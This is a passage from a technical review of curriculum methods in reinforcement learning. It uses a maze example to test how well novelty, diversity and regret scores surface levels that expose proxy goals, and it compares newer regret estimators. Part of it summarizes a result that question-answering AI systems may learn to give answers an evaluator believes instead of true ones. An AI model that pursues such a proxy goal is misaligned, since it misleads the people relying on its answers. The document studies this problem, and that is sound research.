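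The critic's prediction stays at 1 for the first three moves, so the error is 0. On the fourth move the mouse arrives, earns nothing and can earn nothing more, so the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. With the smoothing setting λ at 1, the errors from each step to the end sum to −1. Positive value loss clips each of these sums to 0, so B scores 0. Taking absolute values instead of clipping gives 1, or about 0.93 with the smoothing and discounting that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used. MaxMC subtracts the prediction of 1 from a highest return of 0, so B scores −1, below both harmless levels.

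### Distance depends on what the state records

The mouse's routes on A and A′ share the start square and the corner but differ in the three squares between. If the state is only the mouse's position, the shortest way to turn one route into the other moves these three squares by 2, 4 and 2 steps, so the occupancy distance is (2 + 4 + 2)/5 = 1.6. The mouse takes the same route on A and B, so their distance is 0. It would still be 0 if the record included the mouse's actions, since those are the same too.

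In a buffer with just these three levels, Li and colleagues' method would rank the harmless level, A′, first for diversity and treat A and B as copies of each other.

| What the state records | Distance from A to A′ | Distance from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse's position | 1.6 | 0 |
| The positions of the mouse and the cheese | 1.6 | 8 |
| Grids of zeros and ones for walls, mouse and cheese | 2.2 | 2 |

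B stands out once the state includes the cheese's coordinates, because the cheese has moved four rows and four columns. Straight-line distances would be smaller but would give the same order.

The grids in the last row are closer to what the mouse sees in the published maze experiments. Distance here is the number of marks that differ. Moving the cheese removes one mark and adds another, so the distance is 2 however far the cheese moves. In A′, the extra wall adds 1 to every state, and the mouse's different position adds 2 on three of the five squares. The average is 1 + 6/5 = 2.2, so a single extra wall is enough to make the harmless level score higher than the one with the moved cheese.

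In a full-sized maze the walls matter far more, while the cheese still contributes only 2 differing squares. If each of 169 squares has a 25 per cent chance of being a wall, two random layouts differ in about 63 squares, give or take 6. Of 4,096 random layouts, the one closest to a given layout would typically still differ from it in about 40 squares.

Cheese on a Dish is even harder to handle with a distance measure. On ordinary levels, the cheese and the dish appear together at a location that varies, so both of their positions differ between almost any two levels. A level that separates them is no farther from the others on average, even if the state records both sets of coordinates. It differs in the relation between the objects, which a sum of differences in position doesn't measure.

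### Coverage novelty on the same levels

Coverage novelty compares a rollout with a model of past experience. Suppose all of the mouse's recent experience comes from level A, and the model places one round component, with a standard deviation of one square, on each of the five squares of that route. (The method of Teoh and colleagues would fit the components to the data.) The average negative log-likelihoods are:

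| What the state records | A | A′ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse's position | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| The positions of the mouse and the cheese | 4.5 | 5.1 | 20.5 |

With position alone, A′ again scores highest and B looks entirely familiar. Adding the cheese's coordinates raises B's score by 16 more than A's. That figure assumes a spread of one square in the cheese's position, although the cheese has never moved. With a spread of a tenth of a square, the gap would be 1,600.

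Coverage novelty could also detect the separated objects in Cheese on a Dish. Teoh and colleagues give each component a covariance matrix, which can represent two quantities always varying together. If the fitted matrix reflected that the cheese and dish were always in the same place, a level that separated them would be very unlikely under the model, even though each position was common on its own.

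The example fits poorly with their argument that the critic is less reliable where the student has little experience. On B, the critic's estimate is off by the full reward, even though the mouse has walked the route many times. Searching for unfamiliar routes would lead the teacher away from this error.

### Next-state error on the same levels

The mouse's moves have the same effects on A and B, so next-state error is equal on the two levels at every stage of training. A partly trained model might do worse on A′, where the squares are less familiar, and a fully trained one would have no error on any of the three.

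The regret formula of Cho and colleagues shows where B's regret goes. Take the mouse's first move, up from the centre, when the best move is down:

- The value bracket is 1 − 1 = 0, because the critic correctly predicts that a reward of 1 is available, although for the wrong reason.
- The immediate-reward bracket is 0 − 0 = 0, because neither move earns anything yet.
- The future-value bracket is 1 − 0 = 1, because the critic predicts 1 after the best move, while the mouse's own policy will earn nothing.

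All of the regret is in the future-value bracket, which Cho and colleagues approximate with next-state error. Here the regret comes entirely from the mouse's policy. The model predicts the result of every move perfectly, so its error adds 0 to the score.

### What the end of an episode gives away

So far, we have ended every path when the mouse reaches the corner. In the published cheese mazes, an episode ends when the mouse collects the cheese or after 128 steps. On A the episode still ends after four moves, but on B the mouse could wait in the empty corner for the remaining 124 steps.

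B's rollout now consists almost entirely of the corner square, so its occupancy distance from A rises from 0 to 1.9, more than the 1.6 for A′. The signal would pick the distinguishing level without using the reward or recording the cheese, because the reward determines when the episode ends, and the episode's length affects how often the mouse visits each square.

But if walls sealed the mouse in at its starting square, the distance from A would be 2.0, slightly more than B's. The clue also disappears in Cheese on a Dish, where collecting either object ends the episode, so a mouse that runs to the dish finishes just as quickly on a distinguishing level as on an ordinary one.

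The wait raises the other signals less. When the model records position alone, coverage novelty for B rises only from 2.6 to 2.8, because the corner is already familiar. It could rise further if the model also recorded actions, since the mouse never gets to act in the corner on ordinary levels.

Next-state error can provide a different clue, based on when the cheese disappears. Abdel Sadek and colleagues remove the cheese from the mouse's view once the mouse collects it. A model trained on A might learn that the cheese vanishes when the mouse reaches the corner. On B it would get one mark wrong on the fourth move, for an average error of 0.25 over four moves but only 0.008 over 128. A model that had learned the cheese vanishes when the mouse reaches the *cheese* would make no error.

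### Ensembles on the same levels

Suppose several networks each predict whether reaching the corner will earn a reward. On A and A′ they all correctly predict 1, so the spread is 0. On B, the spread depends on what they have learned.

| Predictions on B | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Four networks: 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Four networks: 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.43 |
| Two heads trained to disagree: 1, 0 | 0.5 |

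The networks have to make these predictions about the corner itself, because the cheese and the corner are both four steps from the start square and have the same expected return from there.

A larger ensemble is more likely to include a network that has learned "cheese", but that network has less effect on the spread. If each network has an independent 1 per cent chance of learning "cheese", four networks will include at least one about 4 per cent of the time. Raising that chance to about 50 per cent would take 69 networks, and if only one of them had learned "cheese", the spread would be only 0.12. Networks trained on the same levels are also probably not independent.

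Training two heads to disagree avoids this dependence on luck, but they have to disagree about the relevant feature. If neither A′ nor B is in the labelled data, one head could learn that the corner gives reward only when (2,3) is open. The heads would then disagree on A′ and agree on B, which would reverse the scores.

For whole policies, the occupancy distance on B is 4.0 between a mouse that goes to the corner and one that goes down and right to the cheese. On A, it is 1.6 between two mice that go to the corner by different routes. Comparing only the final squares would give 8 on B and 0 on A.

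### When an added signal finds the level

If the student has never earned the reward on a level like B, estimated regret there is near zero. An added signal can still find the level if it responds to the feature that separates the two goals. In this maze, occupancy distance and coverage novelty respond to that feature if they record the cheese's coordinates, and an ensemble does if one member has learned a different goal. Occupancy distance can also respond to it indirectly, through episode length.

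An added signal can respond to the feature and still not help B if ordinary differences between levels produce larger scores. Under the replay rule, B has to rank very near the top. In a buffer of 4,096 levels with w = 0.5 and β = 0.3, where B is last for estimated regret, the teacher replays B about 44 per cent of the time if it is first for the added signal. If nine mazes with unusual walls score higher than B, the teacher replays it about 0.02 per cent of the time, slightly less than if it chose levels at random from the buffer.

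### A score cannot supply a missing level

All of these scores reorder the levels the teacher has. If distinguishing levels make up a fraction α of the generator's output, n independent draws include at least one with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

| α | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws | 100,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.00001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

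About 3/α draws give a 95 per cent chance, which is 30,000 draws at α = 0.0001. The published maze runs, with millions of new levels, far exceed that. Runs in a slow simulator might not, because most of the signals can be computed only after the student has played the level. Features computed from the layout alone don't require the student to play, so a teacher that uses them can search more levels, but they bring back the problem of choosing the features.

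### When no available level separates the goals

Suppose the generator can produce only A and A′. Going to the corner is optimal on both, so a corner-seeking mouse has no regret on either, and no ordering of the two will correct the mouse's behavior.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a general version of this result. A training environment is ambiguous between an intended goal and a proxy goal if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training condition. The goals diverge substantially if, under some other condition, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does very badly on the intended one. When both hold, a training method that may produce any agent that plays optimally in training may produce one that pursues the proxy goal elsewhere.

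The proof constructs such an agent:

1. Take an agent that plays optimally for the proxy goal under every condition.
2. Under the training conditions, the two goals have the same optimal policies, so this agent also plays optimally for the intended goal.
3. The training method may therefore produce it.
4. Under the condition where the goals diverge, it does very badly on the intended goal.

A score that reorders levels doesn't affect any of these steps, because the agent plays optimally on every level that the teacher could choose.

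The argument also covers some mazes that the definition of ambiguity excludes. Suppose the mouse can reach the corner, but the cheese is walled off somewhere else. No policy can earn any reward under the cheese goal, so every policy is optimal for it, while only some are optimal for the corner goal. The two sets of optimal policies differ, so the maze isn't strictly ambiguous. But step 2 requires only that every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, which is true here. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this weaker condition to define a level that does not distinguish the goals, so the argument applies whenever α is exactly 0 in their sense.

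The theorem shows only that training may produce the wrong goal. A network that finds cheese easier to learn than corners could still learn the intended goal. The theorem also doesn't cover training methods with another way to prefer one optimal agent over another. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that a designer who has no levels that distinguish the two goals may need something else, such as an agent that can ask an expert for help.

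The paper's main application is an AI system that answers questions and earns a reward when an evaluator judges the answer correct. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, "give the true answer" and "give the answer the evaluator believes" earn the same reward on every question. More varied questions would distinguish these goals only if the evaluator made a mistake on some of those questions.

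### Finding a level is not the same as learning from it

Suppose the teacher has found B and replays it constantly, but the mouse still runs to the corner and gets no reward. The first few failures have some effect because the critic predicted a reward of 1, so the training algorithm makes the moves that led to less reward than predicted less likely. Once the critic has learned to predict 0 on B, the mouse learns almost nothing from further failures, and it has not learned from any of them that reaching the cheese gives a reward.

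The mouse needs to reach the cheese at least occasionally. Suppose each move has a 10 per cent chance of being random, with all four directions equally likely, and the mouse otherwise goes up or left. To reach (5,5) directly, it must move down twice and right twice, and each of those moves has a probability of 0.025. They can come in six orders, so the chance is 6 × 0.025⁴, or about two in a million per episode. A run of 200 million steps spent entirely on B, at 128 steps per episode, would have about 1.6 million episodes and only about four such successes.

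If half of the moves were random, the chance would be about one in 700 per episode. An untrained mouse, moving more or less at random, would often find the cheese in an open grid this small. So an added signal may help most early in training, by keeping B in the buffer while the mouse still explores. Later, the teacher might select B just as often with little effect on the mouse's goal. We could not tell these two cases apart from amplification alone. In the published cheese mazes, regret-based teachers sometimes selected levels like B more often than chance and still produced mice that pursued the proxy goal.

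More frequent selection can do harm if the reward is wrong on the selected levels. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a related result for question answering. Under the paper's assumptions, if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every agent that plays optimally learns to match the evaluator instead of answering honestly. Similarly, if a faulty sensor in the maze rewarded the mouse for reaching the empty corner of B, each replay would strengthen the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that, in practice, designers may specify rewards badly in such rare cases.

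## Costs, lost guarantees and the alternative of better regret scores

Each added signal takes computing time and leaves fewer replays to be chosen by regret. By improving the regret score instead, a designer could keep those replays and perhaps avoid most of the extra computing time. Two research groups proposed new regret scores in 2026.

### The computing bill

The table compares what each signal adds to ordinary replay. The figures for whole systems include the training of the agents.

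| Signal | Extra rollouts | Extra models | Extra fitting or comparison | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between levels (DIPLR) | The student replays the whole buffer on each pass | None | Distances between pairs of levels | None in the main paper |
| Novelty (CENIE) | None | Gaussian mixtures | Ten mixtures per policy update | None in the main paper |
| Prediction error (TRACED) | None | One predictive network | Training that network | 13.78 hours, against 12.94 for ACCEL |
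| Ensemble of critics or predictive models | None if existing rollouts are used | Usually three to five networks in place of one | Training every network | No like-for-like figure for replay |
| Heads trained to disagree (DivDis) | A pool of unlabelled situations | Extra output layers | A second loss on the pool | About twice the computation per training step |
| Population of policies (Enhanced POET) | Every current and past agent plays each level | A whole population | Ranking the agents | About 216,000 core-hours for a full run |

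The amount of computation DIPLR needs depends on the size of the buffer. A full comparison of 1,000 levels takes 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 distances. This number grows quadratically, not exponentially as Teoh and colleagues say, so doubling the buffer roughly quadruples it. Each distance also takes a lot of computation, because two rollouts of 256 steps have 65,536 pairs of points between them, and the algorithm must compare the points in every pair before it can look for the optimal transport plan.

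Li and colleagues' published procedure requires less computation than a full comparison on every pass, because it updates the distance only for the level just played. That takes 999 comparisons but leaves the other levels with old scores. The rollouts may require more computation than the comparisons. If the student trains on 32 levels at a time and half of all passes are replays, refreshing a buffer of 1,000 levels on every pass takes about 62 extra rollouts for each one the student learns from.

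CENIE needs no extra rollouts, and its computation doesn't grow with the buffer. But fitting ten mixtures at each of 30,000 policy updates means 300,000 fits. Choosing among the ten also requires a silhouette score, which uses distances between state-action pairs. A store of 32 full-length maze rollouts has 8,192 state-action pairs, so computing the score in full requires about 34 million distances.

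TRACED's overhead is the best documented. Cho and colleagues averaged ten runs of 10,000 updates, and TRACED took 0.84 hours longer, or about 6 per cent. This difference is only about 1.1 times its standard error, so the true overhead could be close to zero or twice as large.

Adding critics need not multiply a run's total computing time. If training one critic took 10 per cent of that time, training three would add about 20 per cent, because simulating the levels and updating the policy would take as long as before.

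Running times from different studies are not comparable. Cho and colleagues reported 5.8 hours for domain randomization and 14.9 for robust PLR. Mead and colleagues, who used different code and hardware, reported 11.3 hours for domain randomization and 6.9 for PLR.

### The cost in practice time

Suppose a buffer holds 4,096 levels, β is 0.3, and a distinguishing level ranks first for estimated regret but last for novelty. Selecting by regret alone would give it 87 per cent of replays. At w = 0.5 it gets half of that, because the novelty ranking contributes almost nothing. The student would have to train twice as long to practise on the level the same number of times.

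| w | First for regret, last for novelty | Last for regret, first for novelty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | Almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 9% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 44% |
| 1 | Almost 0 | 87% |

The possible loss is much smaller than the possible gain. Mixing the two sets of probabilities can never reduce a level's share of replays by more than the fraction w, but it can raise a neglected level's share from almost nothing to 44 per cent. Even at w = 0.1, the neglected level would be replayed more than 350 times as often as under uniform sampling. This supports using a small w, although the CENIE results described earlier cover only values of 0, 0.5 and 1.

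Halving the share of distinguishing levels matters most near the threshold for learning the intended goal, for which Cheese in the Corner gives a rough guide of 10 per cent. If all the distinguishing levels ranked low for novelty, a mixture with w = 0.5 would cut a share of 30 per cent to about 15, which should still be enough, but a share of 15 per cent to 7.5, which might not be. Staleness dilutes regret further. With 30 per cent of the weight on staleness, only 0.7 × 0.5 = 35 per cent of the replay probability still follows regret.

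TRACED has no such limit on the loss, because it adds prediction error to the score before ranking the levels. Suppose one level has a positive value loss of 0.50 and a prediction error of 0.01, and another has 0.10 and 0.45. With w = 1 the totals are 0.51 and 0.55, so the first level drops to second place. At β = 0.3, that drop alone would cut its share of replays from 87 to 9 per cent.

### What remains of the minimax guarantee

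The minimax-regret theorem assumes a teacher that always picks the levels with the highest regret. Suppose the teacher does this only with probability 1 − w and otherwise picks levels by novelty. Let R be the student's worst-case regret and r the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve. Suppose also that the student's average regret on the teacher's mixture is within ε of the minimum.

1. The student's average regret on the mixture is at least (1 − w)R, since regret is never negative.
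2. A policy with a worst-case regret of r has an average regret of at most r on the same mixture.
3. The student's average is therefore at most r + ε.

Combining the first and third steps gives:

R ≤ (r + ε) / (1 − w)

In a fully visible maze, r is 0. With ε = 0.01, the bound on worst-case regret rises from 0.01 to 0.02 at w = 0.5, so the guarantee is weaker but still useful. In the T-mazes of Beukman and colleagues, r is 1, and the same ε and w raise the bound from 1.01 to 2.02. That bound is useless because regret in these mazes can never exceed 2. With w = 1 there is no bound, because the teacher might never choose a high-regret level.

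This calculation keeps the theorem's other assumptions. Working systems don't fully meet those assumptions, so they never had the full guarantee that a mixture gives up. A mixture may even lower the actual worst-case regret if novelty brings back a level whose high regret the estimator missed.

### Drift away from the levels of interest

An adaptive teacher can also move training away from the levels that the designer cares about. Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, measured the resulting loss with the *ShiftGap*:

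ShiftGap = Σ P(i) · Vᵢ − (1/n) · Σ Vᵢ

ShiftGap is the student's average return on levels as the teacher selects them, minus its average return on the n original training levels. A student that averages 0.9 on the selected levels and 0.6 on the original ones has a ShiftGap of 0.3.

In their maze test, the student sees only the squares next to it and has to find a hidden goal. Moss tends to be near the goal and lava far from it. The designer supplies 512 mazes that follow this pattern. Domain randomization, robust PLR and ACCEL generated levels without regard to the pattern, and their students did poorly both on new mazes that followed it and on the original 512. Putting the 512 mazes in ACCEL's buffer at the start did not prevent its levels from drifting away from the pattern.

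DRED trains a generative model on the supplied mazes, blends pairs of them to produce new ones, and keeps the original mazes prominent early in training. Over five runs, its students achieved about 1.2 times the return of the next best method on 2,048 held-out mazes, and about twice as much on unusual mazes that still followed the pattern.

This result suggests that DRED may not prevent goal misgeneralization. "Follow the moss" resembles a proxy goal, and DRED tries to avoid the mazes that would distinguish it from the real goal, where moss leads the wrong way. Garcin and colleagues want the student to rely on moss, so they treat drift away from ordinary mazes as harmful, but a designer worried about a corner-seeking mouse wants that drift. DRED would probably preserve the corner bias, since at α = 0.001 a set of 512 supplied mazes has about a 60 per cent chance of containing no distinguishing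 level.

Garcin and colleagues also tried a signal that doesn't use reward, in Procgen, a collection of 16 generated video games. It favours levels that a classifier identifies least reliably from the student's internal features, on the theory that a student whose features distinguish individual levels has memorised them. Used alone, this signal produced the smallest gap between training and test returns, but also the worst test returns. Mixing it with the size of the critic's errors was slightly better than using the errors alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Adding a second signal to a reasonable score therefore doesn't always improve even general performance.

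### Students that lose the ability to learn

Adaptive replay may be associated with less stable training. In Kinetix, Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared PLR with domain randomization over five runs of two billion steps. Students trained with PLR earned higher returns but also had larger gradients, less varied internal features, and critics that were worse at ranking outcomes from bad to good. The researchers don't claim that adaptive replay caused these problems.

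They then kept PLR's selection rule and changed the learner. They limited the size of the network's weights and had the critic predict a distribution over ranges of return instead of a single number. Solve rates and returns rose. The same changes helped ACCEL, Sampling For Learnability and domain randomization, so the benefit isn't specific to regret-based replay. When they extended PLR runs on the simplest tasks to five billion steps, returns continued to rise for students with these changes but declined for students without them.

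These problems could affect both regret and the signals added to it. A deteriorating critic distorts any score based on its predictions, and less varied features could weaken a novelty score that uses the network's hidden state, as CENIE's does in mazes. Stabilising the learner also lowered the positive value loss of the replayed levels, even though the rule for choosing them had not changed. A more stable learner might therefore provide some of the gains from an added signal, but Obando-Ceron and colleagues did not test the two together.

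### Maximised Negative Advantage

Mead and colleagues propose a score based on the disappointments that positive value loss discards, where the student does worse than the critic predicted. They call it *Maximised Negative Advantage* (MNA). From step t, let Yⱼ be the reward collected over the next j steps plus the critic's prediction at the end of them:

Yⱼ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γʲ⁻¹rₜ₊ⱼ₋₁ + γʲV(sₜ₊ⱼ)

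The disappointment after n steps is the highest of these estimates minus the last one:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = max(Y₀, …, Yₙ) − Yₙ

If the critic is accurate and the environment has no randomness, the best policy can earn at least the highest estimate, so the difference is a cautious estimate of regret. MNA averages it over different values of n and over the whole rollout:

MNA = C · (1/T) · Σₜ (1 − λ) · Σₙ λⁿ Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾

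C is 0 if the student has never solved the level and 1 otherwise. Without C, an impossible level would score highly whenever the critic overestimated the student's return.

In the distinguishing level B from the worked example, the critic predicts a reward of 1 as the mouse makes its four moves to the empty corner, and the estimate falls to 0 only at the last move. Ignoring discounting and with λ = 0.95, the average disappointment is (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴)/4, or about 0.88. But the mouse has never reached the cheese, so C is 0, which makes the final score 0.

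If the student reached the cheese once by accident, C would become 1, and later runs to the corner would score 0.88 for as long as the critic remained optimistic. MaxMC would still give 0, because it would subtract the critic's prediction of 1 from a highest return of 1. MNA can therefore correct for an overconfident critic, but only after the student has found the cheese once.

Mead and colleagues tested MNA in ordinary mazes, mazes with a key and a locked door, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. The table shows the percentage of test levels solved, averaged over eight runs.

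| Task | Method | Positive value loss | MaxMC | MNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mazes | PLR | 75 | 83 | 92 |
| Ordinary mazes | ACCEL | 87 | 86 | 91 |
| Mazes that require the key | PLR | 3 | 29 | 84 |
| Mazes that require the key | ACCEL | 45 | 72 | 90 |
| Sokoban | PLR | 13 | 36 | 36 |
| Sokoban | ACCEL | 16 | 51 | 21 |

Of these tasks, the key mazes most closely resemble the problem of distinguishing levels. In most random mazes the door isn't in the way, so the student can ignore the key. Only a small share require the key, but all the test mazes did. Domain randomization, which selects levels at random, solved 52 per cent of the test mazes, more than PLR did with either of the older scores. ACCEL with max-latest also did worse than random selection in Keys and Chests. PLR with MNA did better than domain randomization in the key mazes, without any measure of diversity or novelty.

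This is still evidence about skill, because every student was rewarded for reaching the goal square and had to learn to use the key along the way. Solve rates also don't show how often the teacher selected mazes that required the key, so we can't calculate amplification.

MNA did less well when useful levels became harder to generate. With training mazes of 21 by 21 squares, PLR with MNA solved 43 per cent of the test mazes and ACCEL 31 per cent. Mead and colleagues' generator, DEGen, solved 80 per cent. It learns to place walls and objects as the student comes within sight of them, using MNA as its reward, but takes about four times as long to train as PLR or ACCEL. In Sokoban, MNA was far worse than MaxMC when combined with ACCEL. The researchers suggest that many solvable Sokoban levels are already difficult, so a score that favours difficulty helps less.

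PAIRED, which measures regret with a second agent, did not solve the problem either and did extremely poorly in the key mazes. Mead and colleagues think the second agent, which trains on the same levels, was as unlikely as the student to learn to use the key. Two agents that both run to the corner would likewise get the same return on level B.

### Parameter change as a score

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, take a different approach. For each new level, their program makes a trial update to the student's policy, measures how far the network's weights move, and then discards the update. If u stands for the weights and h for the step size, the score is:

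PACE score = (1/h) · ‖u_new − u_old‖²

The score approximates how much a small gradient step on a level improves the student's objective on that level. A step of size h along the gradient g changes the weights from u_old to u_new = u_old + h·g. This improves the objective by about g · (u_new − u_old), which equals the score. For example, if two weights move by 0.03 and −0.04 with a step size of 0.1, the score is 0.0025/0.1 = 0.025. Yuan and colleagues present this as motivation rather than an exact account of training, which makes several passes over the data and limits large gradients.

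The score needs no second set of rollouts, unlike the marginal benefit used in MBeDED, but it needs a trial update for each new level, which robust PLR doesn't. Yuan and colleagues report environment steps but not running times. The 245 million steps they list for every maze method equal 30,000 training batches of 32 rollouts, so the total seems to leave out rollouts used only for scoring.

On 12 mazes designed by people, with ten runs per method, PACE had an interquartile mean solve rate (the average of the middle half of the results) of 0.964, compared with 0.808 for the best alternative, the original PLR. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, at 0.800 to 0.997 for PACE and 0.607 to 0.950 for PLR. Yuan and colleagues also chose their settings from a grid of 210 combinations by performance on these 12 mazes, so the test isn't fully independent. On 51-by-51 mazes, which aren't among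 those 12, PACE solved 72.3 per cent and again beat all the alternatives.

The original PLR ranks levels by the absolute size of the critic's errors, so unlike positive value loss, it also counts cases where the agent did worse than the critic predicted. It beat robust PLR with MaxMC, which had an interquartile mean of 0.733. But the original PLR also trains on new levels, so its ranking score may not explain the difference.

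PACE also came first in Craftax, a survival game with several floors and many kinds of enemy, but the size of its lead is unclear. The main text gives interquartile means of 0.694 for PACE and 0.618 for the second-best method, robust PLR. An appendix table gives 0.750 for PACE, 0.603 for domain randomization in second place, and 0.409 for robust PLR. Average rewards favour PACE on 17 of the 20 individual levels.

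PACE could flag level B before the mouse had reached the cheese. The critic predicts a reward but the mouse gets none, so the trial update should make moves towards the corner less likely, which changes the weights. However, an impossible maze would produce the same prediction error, and PACE doesn't check whether a level is solvable. The score would also fall once the critic had learned to predict 0 on B, even though the true regret would still be 1. The score also ignores the direction of the change, so an update that strengthened corner-seeking could score as highly as one that weakened it.

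### Whether better scores make the added signals unnecessary

Neither group compared its score with DIPLR or CENIE or included a proxy goal. The best evidence for relying on regret is still that ACCEL succeeded with the oracle of Abdel Sadek and colleagues without a diversity or novelty signal. An added signal becomes less useful as an estimator gets closer to that oracle.

The results in the key mazes strengthen this case. DIPLR and CENIE reported gains over positive value loss, the weakest of the three scores in five of Mead and colleagues' six comparisons. In ordinary mazes, replacing positive value loss with MNA raised PLR's solve rate from 75 to 92 per cent. Some of the apparent benefit of diversity and novelty may therefore have come from compensating for a poor regret score.

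The argument for adding signals depends on levels where the student has never earned a reward. MNA scores such levels zero, and PACE's response to them fades as the critic adjusts. A distance measure that includes the cheese's position could rank level B highly from the first rollout and for as long as similar levels stayed rare in the buffer, unless mazes with unusual walls outranked it.

A designer could also combine the two approaches by using MNA instead of positive value loss in the regret part of the mixture and a small w for novelty. This would take little more computation than CENIE, but the designer would still have to choose the right features.

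If the designer can check which levels are solvable, a simpler option is to score those levels by the student's failure rate, which Rutherford and colleagues tested in JaxNav. B then gets the highest possible score for as long as the mouse keeps running to the corner. This method needs enough attempts to estimate the failure rate, but no critic, earlier success or list of features. Added signals are easier to justify in tasks where nobody can tell an impossible level from one that the student always fails.
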